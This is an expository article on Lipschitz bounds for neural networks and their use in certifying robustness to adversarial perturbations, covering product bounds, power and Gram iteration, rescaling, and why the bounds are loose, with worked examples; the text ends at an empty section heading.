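# Layer-wise Lipschitz bounds for neural networks, and the operator-theoretic and algebraic frameworks that tighten and unify them

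## Lipschitz constants and what they certify

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs, so it measures how sensitive the function is to changes in its input. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a mathematician at Bonn, who wrote down an early form of the condition in an 1864 study of Fourier series and later used it to determine when a differential equation has a unique solution. The constant became important in machine learning in the 2010s, after researchers found what they named adversarial examples. A neural network that labels an image correctly may mislabel it after a change too small for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces both histories and explains that testing cannot guarantee robustness to such changes, because a test covers only the perturbations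 that someone tried.

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a network's output can move when its input changes by a given amount. If the winning class leads by more than the output can move, no perturbation of that size can change the decision. Computing the exact constant is infeasible for networks of practical size, so practitioners use upper bounds. The usual one, the product bound, multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. It is easy to compute but often far too large. Much of the mathematics in this area is about finding smaller bounds that a computer can still evaluate.

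### The constant and the network

For a function f, the Lipschitz constant L(f) is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The bars stand for the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. If L(f) = 5, an input change of length 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. A function whose constant is at most 1 is called nonexpansive, or 1-Lipschitz.

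A feedforward network with m layers alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function φ, the activation, which acts on each coordinate separately:

x₀ = x, xₖ = φ(Wₖ xₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, m − 1, f(x) = W_m x_{m−1} + b_m.

The matrices Wₖ hold the weights and the vectors bₖ hold the biases. The most common activation is ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The model also covers convolutions and, once training is over, batch normalization, since both are linear maps. It does not cover the self-attention in transformers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

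For a single linear layer the constant is easy to state. The operator norm of a matrix W is the greatest length that W can give to a vector of length 1:

‖W‖ = max ‖Wv‖ over all v with ‖v‖ = 1.

For inputs x and y, the outputs of the layer Wx + b differ by W(x − y), so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖W‖. If W is diagonal with entries 3 and ½, for example, the constant is 3. No comparable formula exists for a network with activations between its weight matrices.

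### From pairs of inputs to the Jacobian

The definition compares all pairs of inputs. An equivalent form looks at one input at a time. By a theorem of Rademacher, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of volume zero. Where the derivative exists, the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives, is the best linear approximation to f near x, and

L(f) = sup ‖J(x)‖,

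with the supremum taken over the points of differentiability. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use this identity as the basis for their estimates.

The proof has two halves. Take a unit vector v that J(x) stretches by the full factor ‖J(x)‖. The quotient ‖f(x + tv) − f(x)‖ / t is at most L(f) for every t > 0, and it tends to ‖J(x)‖ as t shrinks. So no Jacobian norm exceeds L(f). For the converse, add up small steps along the straight segment from x to y:

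f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt.

The norm of the integrand is at most sup ‖J‖ times ‖y − x‖, so the norm of the left-hand side is too. The segment may run along a kink, where J does not exist, but an arbitrarily small sideways shift avoids this, and the inequality also holds for the original segment because f is continuous. The segment must also stay inside the domain, so Luo and colleagues require a convex domain. On a horseshoe-shaped domain, a function can have a small slope everywhere and still take very different values at the two tips, which lie close together.

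For a network, the chain rule turns the Jacobian into a product:

J(x) = W_m D_{m−1}(x) W_{m−1} ⋯ D₁(x) W₁.

Each Dₖ(x) is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the activations in layer k at the input x. With ReLU, each slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the network is linear on each of finitely many regions, and L(f) is the largest norm among the matrices of these linear maps. In general there are too many regions to check, and Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L(f) exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

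Software can compute the wrong derivative at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a derivative of 2 at x = 0, where the true derivative is 1. Maximizing the computed derivatives would therefore give a Lipschitz constant of 2 instead of 1. The parameter settings for which the chain rule can fail in this way have measure zero, but hand-built networks can easily have them.

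### The certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), …, f_C(x), and predicts the class with the highest. The prediction itself jumps at a decision boundary, so the Lipschitz constant in question is always that of the score vector f. Let y be the predicted class and let the margin be its lead over the runner-up:

M(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x) over j ≠ y.

Fix a rival class j and follow the difference f_y − f_j. It is the inner product of f with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation δ of the input can change the difference by at most √2 L ‖δ‖, where L is L(f) or any upper bound on it. Hence

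f_y(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ M(x) − √2 L ‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < M(x) / (√2 L). This holds for every rival at once, so no perturbation shorter than

R(x) = M(x) / (√2 L)

can change the predicted class. R(x) is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the result in this form.

Suppose three classes receive the scores 4.1, 1.3 and 0.6, and L = 10. The margin is 2.8, and the radius is 2.8 / (10√2), or about 0.198. A perturbation of that length moves the score vector by at most 1.98. In the worst case, the first score falls by 1.4 and the second rises by 1.4, which brings both to 2.7. The √2 appears because changing two scores by 1.4 each moves the vector by 1.4√2, or about 1.98. If a better method proves L = 5 for the same network, the radius doubles to 0.396. Because L is in the denominator, halving it doubles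 the radius of every input without any retraining.

The constant √2 depends on the norm. If both input and score changes are measured by the largest change in any single coordinate, each score can move by the full amount that L allows, and 2 replaces √2. This follows from the general formula of Brau and colleagues. In the Euclidean case, √2 L is only an upper bound on the sensitivity of a score difference. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper bound for networks whose last layer is linear with rows w₁, …, w_C. If L′ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, then L′ ‖w_y − w_j‖ can replace √2 L for the rival class j. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) directly bounds the Lipschitz constant of f_y − f_j for each pair of classes.

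The certified radius depends on both the margin and the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all the scores by 100 increases both a hundredfold and leaves the radius unchanged, while a nonexpansive network with tiny margins has tiny radii. The certificate guarantees only stability. As Brau and colleagues stress, a network that is confidently wrong at x remains wrong throughout the certified ball. The usual summary figure, certified accuracy, is therefore the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some stated value. At a stated radius of 0.3, the input in the example above counts toward certified accuracy with L = 5 but not with L = 10, provided the first class is the right one.

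Robustness can also be certified by complete verification or randomized smoothing. Complete verification decides whether any perturbation within a given radius changes the network's prediction, a problem that is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives certified radii of up to about 3 for smoothing, compared with about 0.5 for Lipschitz methods. However, smoothing needs 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and, once L is known, takes a single evaluation of the network.

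### Upper bounds, local constants and samples

The derivation above works for any L that is at least L(f). An overestimate of L(f) gives a radius that is valid but smaller than necessary. The bound's looseness is its ratio to the true constant, and the radius shrinks by exactly that factor. If L is below L(f), the radius may be invalid. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, apply the same standard to training. They require any substitute for the Lipschitz constant to be a valid upper bound first, and then as tight as possible.

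The constant L(f) is global because it covers all pairs of inputs. A local constant covers only pairs within a given set, such as a ball around one image, and can be much smaller. The function ReLU(10x − 50) has global constant 10 but is flat for all x below 5, so its local constant there is 0. However, a local constant certifies nothing outside its set. If the margin is again 2.8 and a local bound of 2 holds in a ball of radius 0.3, the formula gives 0.99, but the certified radius is 0.3, where the ball ends. A local bound must also be recomputed for each input, and Kuang and colleagues note that the usual technique, which tracks the range of every neuron over the set, becomes uninformative when the set is large.

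Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each of these distinctions matters in practice by comparing four quantities, in increasing order: the margin divided by their upper bound, the margin divided by the global constant, the margin divided by the local constant, and the smallest perturbation that fools the network. For an ordinarily trained network, the successive quantities differed by estimated factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. Nearly all the looseness came from the upper bound, and very little from using the global constant instead of the local one. After training that enlarged the margins relative to the bound, the factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the largest gradients they found in place of the true constants, which were unavailable, so the upper bound for the ordinarily trained network may be loose by a factor of less than 39.9.

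A sampled estimate of the Lipschitz constant can be used for diagnosis but not for certification. The largest Jacobian norm over a sample of inputs is a lower estimate of the constant, because the steepest point may lie between the samples. Jordan and Dimakis measured the error on small networks using a slow but exact algorithm, for local constants and perturbations measured by the largest coordinate change. On networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, random sampling came out 42% too low on average. A radius computed from such a value would be about 1.7 times too large. CLEVER, a method that extrapolates from sampled gradients, was 37% too low on those networks and 28% too high on networks trained on synthetic data, so its output is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The product bound, adapted to this norm, was 213% too high on the digit networks and 997% too high on the synthetic-data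 networks. It was the least accurate of the eight methods on both tests, but it supports a valid certificate, unlike the two sampling methods, because it is always an upper bound.

### Singular values, matrix order and slopes

Tighter bounds rely on a few standard tools, including the singular values of a matrix W, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. W maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes (some may be zero). The largest singular value is ‖W‖.

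For symmetric matrices A and B, the statement A ⪯ B means that vᵀ(B − A)v ≥ 0 for every vector v; in other words, B − A is positive semidefinite. This is different from comparing entries. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has only positive entries, but v = (1, −1) gives −2, so it is not positive semidefinite. Some pairs are not comparable at all, for instance the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1). The order matters here because vᵀWᵀWv = ‖Wv‖², which makes

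‖W‖ ≤ L the same statement as WᵀW ⪯ L² I,

where I is the identity matrix. A claim about a Lipschitz constant becomes a matrix inequality.

A semidefinite program minimizes a linear function of some unknowns, subject to the condition that a matrix depending linearly on them is positive semidefinite. For example, minimizing ρ subject to WᵀW ⪯ ρI gives ρ = ‖W‖². These problems are convex, so a solver can find the global minimum to any desired accuracy, though the computation required grows quickly with the size of the matrix.

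The last tool describes activations. A scalar function φ is slope-restricted on [α, β] if every chord of its graph has a slope between α and β. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are all slope-restricted on [0, 1]. Write Δ for the difference between two inputs and Δφ for the difference between the outputs. Then, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, observe, the two limits on the slope combine into one quadratic inequality, (Δφ − αΔ)(Δφ − βΔ) ≤ 0. On [0, 1] it reads

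(Δφ)² ≤ Δφ · Δ.

Operator theorists call this property firm nonexpansiveness. It is stronger than |Δφ| ≤ |Δ| because it also rules out negative slopes. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the gain with the function φ(μx) − φ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. If the slopes of φ can lie anywhere in [−1, 1], the best possible bound is μ + λ. If they lie in [0, 1], the bound drops to μ because the two terms cannot reinforce each other.

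### Two small networks

Two networks with one input, two ReLU neurons and no biases are enough to tell many of the bounds apart. They share the first weight matrix, a column with entries 1 and −1, and differ in one sign of the second:

| | W₁ | W₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, −1)ᵀ | (1, 1) | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = \|x\| |
| Network B | (1, −1)ᵀ | (1, −1) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x |

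Both networks have Lipschitz constant 1. For network A, the triangle inequality gives | |x| − |y| | ≤ |x − y|, with equality whenever x and y have the same sign. Network B returns its input unchanged, so output distances equal input distances.

The Jacobian formula gives the same result. For x > 0, only the first neuron is on, so D₁ has diagonal (1, 0) and W₂D₁W₁ equals 1 in both networks. For x < 0, only the second neuron is on, and the product is −1 in network A and 1 in network B. No input switches on both neurons, but the norms of the individual weight matrices don't reflect this. Each norm is √2, so their product is 2.

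## The product of layer norms

The product bound follows from a simple rule for compositions. Suppose the output of a function h is the input of a function g. Then for all x and y

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(y))‖ ≤ L(g) ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L(g) L(h) ‖x − y‖,

so the composition has Lipschitz constant at most L(g) L(h). A feedforward network is a long composition of this kind. The map Wₖx + bₖ in layer k contributes a factor of ‖Wₖ‖. An activation whose slopes lie between −1 and 1 cannot increase the difference in any coordinate, so it contributes at most 1. Multiplying the factors gives the product bound:

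L(f) ≤ ‖W_m‖ ‖W_{m−1}‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

An activation whose slope can exceed 1 needs its own factor in the product. Luo and colleagues give about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Ten GELU layers multiply the bound by 1.13¹⁰, or about 3.4, and a certificate that omits this factor may be invalid. The sigmoid's steepest slope is ¼, so a factor of 1 is safe, but over four sigmoid layers it makes the bound 256 times as large as a factor of ¼ would.

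The bound first appeared in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues computed the factors for AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The factors range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and their product is about 790,000, before accounting for pooling and normalization. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalizing the layer norms during training.

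### Sums, pooling and computation graphs

Many networks have branches. When two branches add their outputs, the triangle inequality gives L(g + h) ≤ L(g) + L(h). A residual block computes x + g(x), and the identity has constant 1, so the block has constant at most 1 + L(g). These bounds multiply across blocks, so fifty blocks with L(g) = 0.1 give a bound of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The sum rule can overestimate because it allows for both branches changing the output in the same direction. For x − ReLU(x) it gives 2, although the function equals min(x, 0) and has constant 1. When a network concatenates the outputs of two branches instead of adding them, the constant is at most √(L(g)² + L(h)²).

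Max-pooling replaces each small window of an image with its largest entry. A window's maximum changes by no more than the largest change in any of its entries. If the windows do not overlap, summing the squares over all windows shows that the layer is nonexpansive. Szegedy and colleagues state this for max-pooling in general, but it fails when windows overlap. With windows (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃), changing the input from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), a distance of 1, changes the output from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a distance of √2. AlexNet's pooling windows are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, so one pixel can lie in four windows, and the correct factor for each pooling layer is √4 = 2. Average pooling over non-overlapping windows of n pixels has Lipschitz constant 1/√n.

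Scaman and Virmaux turned these rules into an algorithm, AutoLip, for any function that a program computes in a sequence of differentiable steps. Let step k compute a value θₖ from earlier values by a function gₖ. AutoLip sets L₀ = 1 for the input and then computes

Lₖ = Σ max ‖∂gₖ/∂θᵢ‖ Lᵢ, summed over all i < k,

where the maximum runs over all values that the arguments of gₖ might take. The last Lₖ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole function. One of their examples is

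f(x) = ln(1 + e^{x/2}) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, with ω ≥ 0.

The step x/2 has constant ½, and so does the logarithmic term built on it. The sine has constant 1, so the expression inside the bars has constant ½ + ω, and taking the absolute value does not increase this. Adding the logarithmic term's ½ gives a total of 1 + ω. This bound is exact because all the slopes add up at large x with cos x = −1. For a plain feedforward network, AutoLip returns the product bound.

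Expanding the recursion gives a sum over all paths from input to output, with the constants multiplied along each path. Luo and colleagues prove a bound in this form. AutoLip covered general graphs in 2018, although their paper describes earlier explicit bounds as limited to sequential networks. The recursion is the practical way to evaluate the sum, because a stack of 50 residual blocks has 2⁵⁰ paths but AutoLip needs only one pass through the stack.

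### Self-attention has no finite factor

AutoLip can assign the factor ‖W‖ to the step Wx because W is fixed after training. A product of two quantities that both depend on the input has no such factor. The simplest case is x · x, whose slope grows without limit. Dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformers, contains products of this kind. Its input is a matrix X whose n rows, called tokens, represent the elements of a sequence, and its output is

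softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) X W_V.

W_Q, W_K and W_V are trained matrices, d is the number of columns of W_K, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The scores are quadratic in X.

A sequence of three numbers, 0, t and −t, is enough to show the effect when all three trained matrices equal 1. The first output is a weighted average of the tokens, and at this input each weight is ⅓. Raising the first token slightly above 0 shifts weight from −t to t. A larger t makes the weight shift faster and widens the gap between the two values. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

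One such layer on an unbounded domain makes the product bound infinite and every certified radius zero. A finite factor requires a limit on the inputs or a different layer. Luo and colleagues quote a bound for inputs in a ball, but it contains a factor of n(n + 1) for n tokens, which exceeds a million at 1,000 tokens. Using the bound also requires proving that each attention layer's inputs stay in that ball. Replacing the dot products with distances between tokens gives a layer with a finite global constant, but Delattre and Cao report that this layer's known bound grows like n log n, and they consider such bounds vacuous for sequences of several thousand tokens.

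### Power iteration

For fully connected and convolutional layers, the remaining task is to compute ‖W‖, the largest singular value. A full singular value decomposition gives it directly but is slow for large matrices. The standard alternative is power iteration:

1. Draw a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute WᵀWv and divide it by its length to get a new v.
3. Repeat step 2 as often as desired, then return ‖Wv‖.

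This works because v is a combination of the right singular vectors of W, and multiplying v by WᵀW multiplies each coefficient cᵢ by σᵢ², where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values. At each step, all the other coefficients shrink relative to c₁ by a factor of at least (σ₁/σ₂)², so v turns toward the direction that W stretches most. If σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, this factor is only about 1.02, and convergence is slow.

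The same expansion shows why the result is not a certificate. Since v has length 1, the squares cᵢ² sum to 1, and

‖Wv‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + ⋯ ≤ σ₁².

Every finite run therefore returns a value at or below the true norm, up to rounding. A product of such values may be smaller than the network's Lipschitz constant, in which case it is not a valid upper bound. The gap between a run's value and the true norm depends on σ₂ and on the random start, which the user does not normally know.

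For convolutional layers, the size of the matrix is also a problem. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image corresponds to a matrix with 65,536 rows and as many columns. Scaman and Virmaux avoid building this matrix by using ordinary automatic differentiation to carry out step 2. This works because, for an affine layer f, the vector WᵀWv is the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖² with respect to v.

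A shortcut that takes less computation, common in training, is to reshape the convolution kernel into a small matrix and compute that matrix's norm. This is not safe for certification because it can underestimate the norm of the convolution. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel of ones becomes a row of nine ones with norm 3, but the convolution multiplies every pixel of a constant image by 9, except near the edges.

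### Gram iteration

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proposed a method that approaches the norm from above. Start with G₁ = W and repeatedly form G_{t+1} = GₜᵀGₜ (with complex entries, the conjugate transpose). Each step squares all the singular values, so those of Gₜ are the σᵢ raised to the power 2^{t−1}. The Frobenius norm ‖Gₜ‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Taking the matching root gives

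‖Gₜ‖_F^(1/2^{t−1}) = (Σ σᵢ^(2^t))^(1/2^t) ≥ σ₁.

The inequality holds because the sum contains the term for σ₁ and no negative terms. As t grows, that term dominates and the bound converges to σ₁. In practice, the program rescales the matrix at each step to avoid overflow and must undo the scaling at the end to keep the bound valid.

The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and ½ has norm 3. Power iteration, started from v = (1, 1)/√2, approaches this value from below, while the other method approaches it from above.

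| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.151 | 3.041 |
| 1 | 2.9989 | 3.0006 |
| 2 | 2.9999991 | 3.0000002 |

The difference in speed appears when the singular values are close together. On 100 random matrices of size 2000 × 1000, Delattre and colleagues found that Gram iteration always converged within 15 steps, while power iteration sometimes took 5,000.

Gram iteration stores and multiplies matrices, which is impractical for the full matrix of a convolution. If the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding), a Fourier transform splits that matrix into n² small blocks for an n × n image. Each block has one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The norm of the layer is the largest block norm, and Gram iteration bounds all the block norms in parallel.

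Small errors per layer matter because the product compounds them. Delattre and colleagues compared product bounds for VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, with a reference from 100 steps of power iteration. Gram iteration gave 1.14 times the reference, and a rival method based on a looser layer bound gave 23.9 times. An exact decomposition of the circularly padded layers also gave 1.14 but took 525 seconds instead of 0.1, so the extra 14% comes from the difference in padding, not from Gram iteration. The rival method's formula is an upper bound, but the method uses power iteration to compute it, and on one layer of another network, ResNet18, it returned 2.03, below the reference of 2.05. The reference can only be too low, so 2.03 is not a valid upper bound for that layer.

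Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, and a bound computed for circular padding may not hold for them. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, −1) on three pixels has norm √3 (about 1.73) with circular padding and about 1.80 with zero padding. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends Gram iteration to zero padding. The method repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself, padded so that nothing is cut off, and uses the entries of the resulting kernel to bound the norm of the convolution's matrix.

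### Other norms

The composition rule works in any norm, provided that the norm on the output of each layer is also the norm on the input of the next. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, recommend two alternatives to the Euclidean norm. The ℓ₁ norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest of them. The corresponding matrix norms are

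‖W‖₁ = the largest column sum of |W|,
‖W‖∞ = the largest row sum of |W|,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries. Both need only additions and comparisons, so there is no iteration to stop too early.

The norm should match the perturbations of interest. If every pixel may change by up to ε, ℓ∞ is the natural choice. A Euclidean certificate can also cover this case, but for an image of 784 pixels it must hold for perturbations of Euclidean length up to √784 · ε = 28ε.

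Changing the norm may change the factors without changing their product. In networks A and B, the factors are √2 and √2 in the Euclidean norm, 2 and 1 in ℓ₁, and 1 and 2 in ℓ∞, so the product is 2 in all three norms.

The ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms of a matrix do not depend on the signs of its entries. Pintore and Després use this to prove that, in these two norms, the norm of |W_m| ⋯ |W₁| is also a valid bound and is never larger than the product bound. For diagonal layers with entries (3, ½) and (½, 3), this bound is 1.5, while the product of the norms is 9.

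### When the bound is exact

For a single layer, the product bound is often exact. Kuang and colleagues prove this for φ(Wx + b) when W is a generic square matrix, and therefore invertible. Let z₀ be a point where φ is steepest. Since W is invertible, some input x₀ makes every coordinate of Wx₀ + b equal z₀. At x₀ all neurons have the same slope φ′(z₀), so the Jacobian is φ′(z₀)W, and its norm equals the bound.

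Without the assumption of a square matrix, a layer's constant can be smaller than the norm of its matrix. In the first layer of network A, the matrix has norm √2, but the layer has constant 1 because no input activates both neurons. With a bias of 1 on each neuron, both are active for −1 < x < 1, and the constant is √2.

Two linear layers satisfy ‖W₂W₁‖ = ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ exactly when W₁ maps some input that it stretches most to a direction that W₂ also stretches most. This means that a leading left singular vector of W₁ is also a leading right singular vector of W₂. Kuang and colleagues show that for a deep linear network with square matrices whose product is the identity, the product bound equals the true constant of 1 only if each matrix's singular values are all equal. If one layer stretches some directions more than others, other layers must undo the difference, but the product bound includes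 only the largest stretch in each layer.

Scaman and Virmaux show that when there are activations between the layers, the product bound is exact only if the diagonal matrices of slopes also map each leading singular vector to the next. In network B the two weight matrices are perfectly aligned, so without the ReLUs the network would compute 2x, which matches the product bound of 2. The ReLUs reduce the Lipschitz constant to 1. Adding a bias of 1 to both neurons gives ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals 2x between −1 and 1, so the bound is exact again.

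## Why the product overestimates

The product bound uses only the norm of each weight matrix. The true constant also depends on the directions each matrix stretches, the biases, and the combinations of neurons an input can activate. Ignoring any of these can make the bound too large, and the errors multiply across the layers of a deep network.

### Layers that stretch different directions

The first cause appears even in linear networks. Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and ½, let R rotate the plane by an angle θ, and consider the two-layer network with weight matrices W and WR. Each matrix has norm 3, so the product bound is 9 for every θ. The true constant is ‖WRW‖, which is 9 at 0°, 6.53 at 45°, 4.84 at 60° and 1.5 at 90°, where the second layer halves the component that the first layer tripled.

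Wide layers are rarely aligned by chance. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.03, so the directions are almost perpendicular.

Network A, which has ReLUs, shows the same problem. Its first matrix produces only multiples of (1, −1), and its second matrix responds only to the perpendicular direction (1, 1). Without the ReLUs, the network would compute x − x = 0. With them, one of the two terms is always zero, so nothing cancels and the constant is 1, which is still half the product bound.

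### Neurons that are never active together

In network B, whose matrices are aligned, the looseness comes entirely from the ReLUs. Let d₁ and d₂ be the slopes of the two neurons. The derivative is d₁ − d₂ for network A and d₁ + d₂ for network B. If both slopes could take any value between 0 and 1, the derivative of network A would stay between −1 and 1, but that of network B could reach 2. A bound that accounts for the slopes can therefore be exact for network A without using any information about the inputs. To be exact for network B, it must also exclude d₁ = d₂ = 1, which no input produces.

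A dead neuron is an extreme case, since no input activates it at all. Kuang and colleagues give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

Since y is never negative, the second ReLU never receives a positive number, so z is always 0. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is 1000² = 10⁶. Deleting the second neuron would remove the excess without changing the function, but that requires proving that the neuron always outputs 0.

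That can be very difficult in a deep network. In another of their examples, t is the output of an earlier neuron, l < u are two thresholds, and the network computes

α ReLU(u − l − ReLU(t − l)), with α = 10⁶.

This expression is constant for t below l and for t above u, and has slope −10⁶ in between. The Lipschitz constant therefore depends on whether any input to the network puts t between l and u. Deciding whether a neuron can reach a given range of values is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can remove this looseness from every network.

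### Biases

Biases do not appear in the product bound, although they determine where each neuron switches on. Kuang and colleagues show how much this can matter using a network with d neurons, where d is even. Neuron i computes ReLU(x + bᵢ), and the output layer adds the results with alternating signs, starting with −1. Both weight matrices have norm √d, so the product bound is d for any choice of biases.

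If every bias is 1, the terms cancel in pairs and the output is always 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the output is

(d/2) (ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1)),

which has slope −d/2 between −1 and 1. With 100 neurons, the product bound is 100 in both cases, while the true constant is 0 in the first and 50 in the second. A similar construction works for tanh. There, shifting half of the neurons by 1 raises the constant from 0 to at least 0.29d.

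The example also shows a limit on every other method that uses only the weights. Such a method gives the same bound for both choices of biases, so a valid bound must be at least d/2, even for the network whose output is always 0. The semidefinite certificates of Fazlyab and colleagues have this limit because they do not use the biases.

The situation is worse with a sine activation. Suppose a network adds the outputs of 2d neurons that compute sin(x + bᵢ). With zero biases, it computes 2d sin x, and its Lipschitz constant of 2d equals the product bound. With biases π, 2π, 3π and so on, neighbouring terms cancel and the constant is 0. Both networks have the same weights, so any valid bound based on the weights alone must be at least 2d, which is infinitely loose for the second network.

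Setting all the biases of a ReLU network to zero never increases its Lipschitz constant. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact for its lower bounds. For any t > 0, the function f(tx)/t has the same Lipschitz constant as f. Because ReLU(ts) = t ReLU(s), this function is a network with the same weights as f and with biases divided by t. As t grows, the biases vanish and the function converges to the network without biases, whose constant therefore cannot exceed L(f). For example, Network B has constant 1 without biases and 2 when both biases are 1.

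### Rescaling a neuron

The product of the layer norms can also depend on how each neuron is scaled. Because ReLU(ts) = t ReLU(s) for t > 0, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by t and dividing its outgoing weights by t leaves the function unchanged but can change the norms of both weight matrices.

Dividing the first neuron's incoming weight in network A by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 100 changes the matrices to (0.01, −1)ᵀ and (100, 1), but the network still computes |x|. The norm of the first matrix falls only from 1.41 to 1.00, because the second neuron's weight is still −1, while the norm of the second matrix rises from 1.41 to 100. The product bound therefore rises from 2 to 100, and a larger factor would raise it further. Kuang and colleagues conclude that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound.

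The same rescaling symmetry affects bounds on how far the output moves when the weights, rather than the input, change. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, show that such bounds can be arbitrarily pessimistic if they depend on the scaling. They avoid this by using the products of the weights along each path through the network, which rescaling does not change. They also mention minimizing a bound over all rescalings, but caution that the minimum may be difficult to compute.

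Kuang and colleagues attempt this minimization for the product bound. They choose diagonal matrices Λ₁, …, Λ_{m−1} with positive entries and minimize

‖W_m Λ_{m−1}‖ ‖Λ_{m−1}⁻¹ W_{m−1} Λ_{m−2}‖ ⋯ ‖Λ₁⁻¹ W₁‖.

Every choice of Λ gives a valid bound, even for activations such as tanh, where rescaling a neuron changes the function. This holds because diagonal matrices commute. If D is the diagonal matrix of slopes in a layer, then ΛDΛ⁻¹ = D, so the extra matrices cancel in the Jacobian.

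Rescaling can also remove looseness that comes from misaligned directions. In the linear example with weight matrices W and WR, choosing Λ₁ = W turns the product into ‖WRW‖ ‖I‖, which equals the true constant. In other networks, rescaling does not improve the bound. For a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, let uᵢ and vᵢ be the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest product bound over all rescalings is Σ |uᵢvᵢ|. This equals 2 for networks A and B, so their original scaling was optimal.

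To measure the effect in a trained network, Kuang and colleagues used a classifier for MNIST handwritten digits with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each, and ten outputs. They trained it to at least 97% test accuracy, then optimized the 200 scaling factors with a standard quasi-Newton method. For comparison, they ran ECLipsE, a layer-by-layer version of the semidefinite approach.

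| Method | Bound | Time | Certified radius relative to product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – | 1.00 |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s | 1.22 |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s | 1.50 |

Rescaling closed 4.84 of the 8.90 gap between the product bound and ECLipsE, or 54%, in about a ninth of the time. The share is 49% when measured by ratios, which are more natural for certified radii. Rescaling probably removed a smaller share of the total looseness, because ECLipsE's 17.88 is also only an upper bound and the true constant may be well below it. The result comes from a single small network. Kuang and colleagues add that the difference between the two methods almost disappears in some other cases, such as after training with an adaptive optimizer, but they give no figures.

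### How the excess grows with depth

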